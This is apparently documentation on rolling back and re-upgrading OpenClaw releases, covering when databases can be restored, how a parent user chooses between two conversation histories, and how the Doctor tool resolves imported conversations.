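Each row applies to an update from the previous release. In the first five rows, a schema-neutral rollback was impossible once the migration had finished. Before that, the updater could stop safely because it tested the new version on copies of the data while the old Gateway kept running.

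By late October, the updater could sometimes restore the databases as well. OpenClaw allowed this only if the Gateway had been off when the updater copied them, the new version had never been allowed to start, and nothing, including Doctor, had written to the databases since. This helps if Doctor fails before writing anything, but not if the parent finds a bug two weeks later.

In September, if a rollback was refused, the updater could let an AI agent try to repair the new version. By default, the agent had three turns and ten minutes in total, and it was not allowed to delete databases or change credentials. The late October documentation instead describes an optional diagnosis after a failed update.

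### Upgrading again

Before upgrading again, the parent should check that a newer release has fixed the problem that made them go back. They should also make a new backup of the old release's data, because the earlier backup lacks any conversations they have had since.

Users who ran the older release with a separate state directory can stop the old Gateway, reinstall the newer release and point it at `~/.openclaw` again. Their earlier conversations are still there. Conversations from the temporary agent remain in its own directory and do not appear in the main history.

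After restoring a backup, the parent has to choose between two histories. They can import the restored v2026.7.1 directory as they did the first time, which keeps what happened on the old release but not the packing list. Or they can put `~/.openclaw-new` back and use the release that wrote it, or a newer one. This brings back the packing list but loses anything from the period on v2026.7.1.

OpenClaw does not document a way to merge the two directories, and it warns against copying individual tables between databases. The parent can export important conversations from the directory they do not choose and keep that directory as a backup.

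A very old release may have worked with restored files next to the SQLite databases. In that case, both histories are in the same directory, and Doctor can compare them. OpenClaw's September instructions are to use the normal import checks before importing again. Under the rules from late October, the likely results are:

| Conversation | What happened on the older release | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
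| school trip | nothing | Doctor archives the matching file again |
| sign-up page | nothing | Doctor keeps the longer version in SQLite and archives the file |
| sign-up page | the parent added five events | the two versions conflict |
| packing list | it was not visible | it reappears from SQLite |
| a new conversation | the parent began it there | Doctor imports it |

The two versions of the conversation conflict because they share the first 30 events, but SQLite then has 12 from the newer release and the file has five from the older one. The parent can avoid this by starting a new conversation on the older release instead of continuing the one about the sign-up page.
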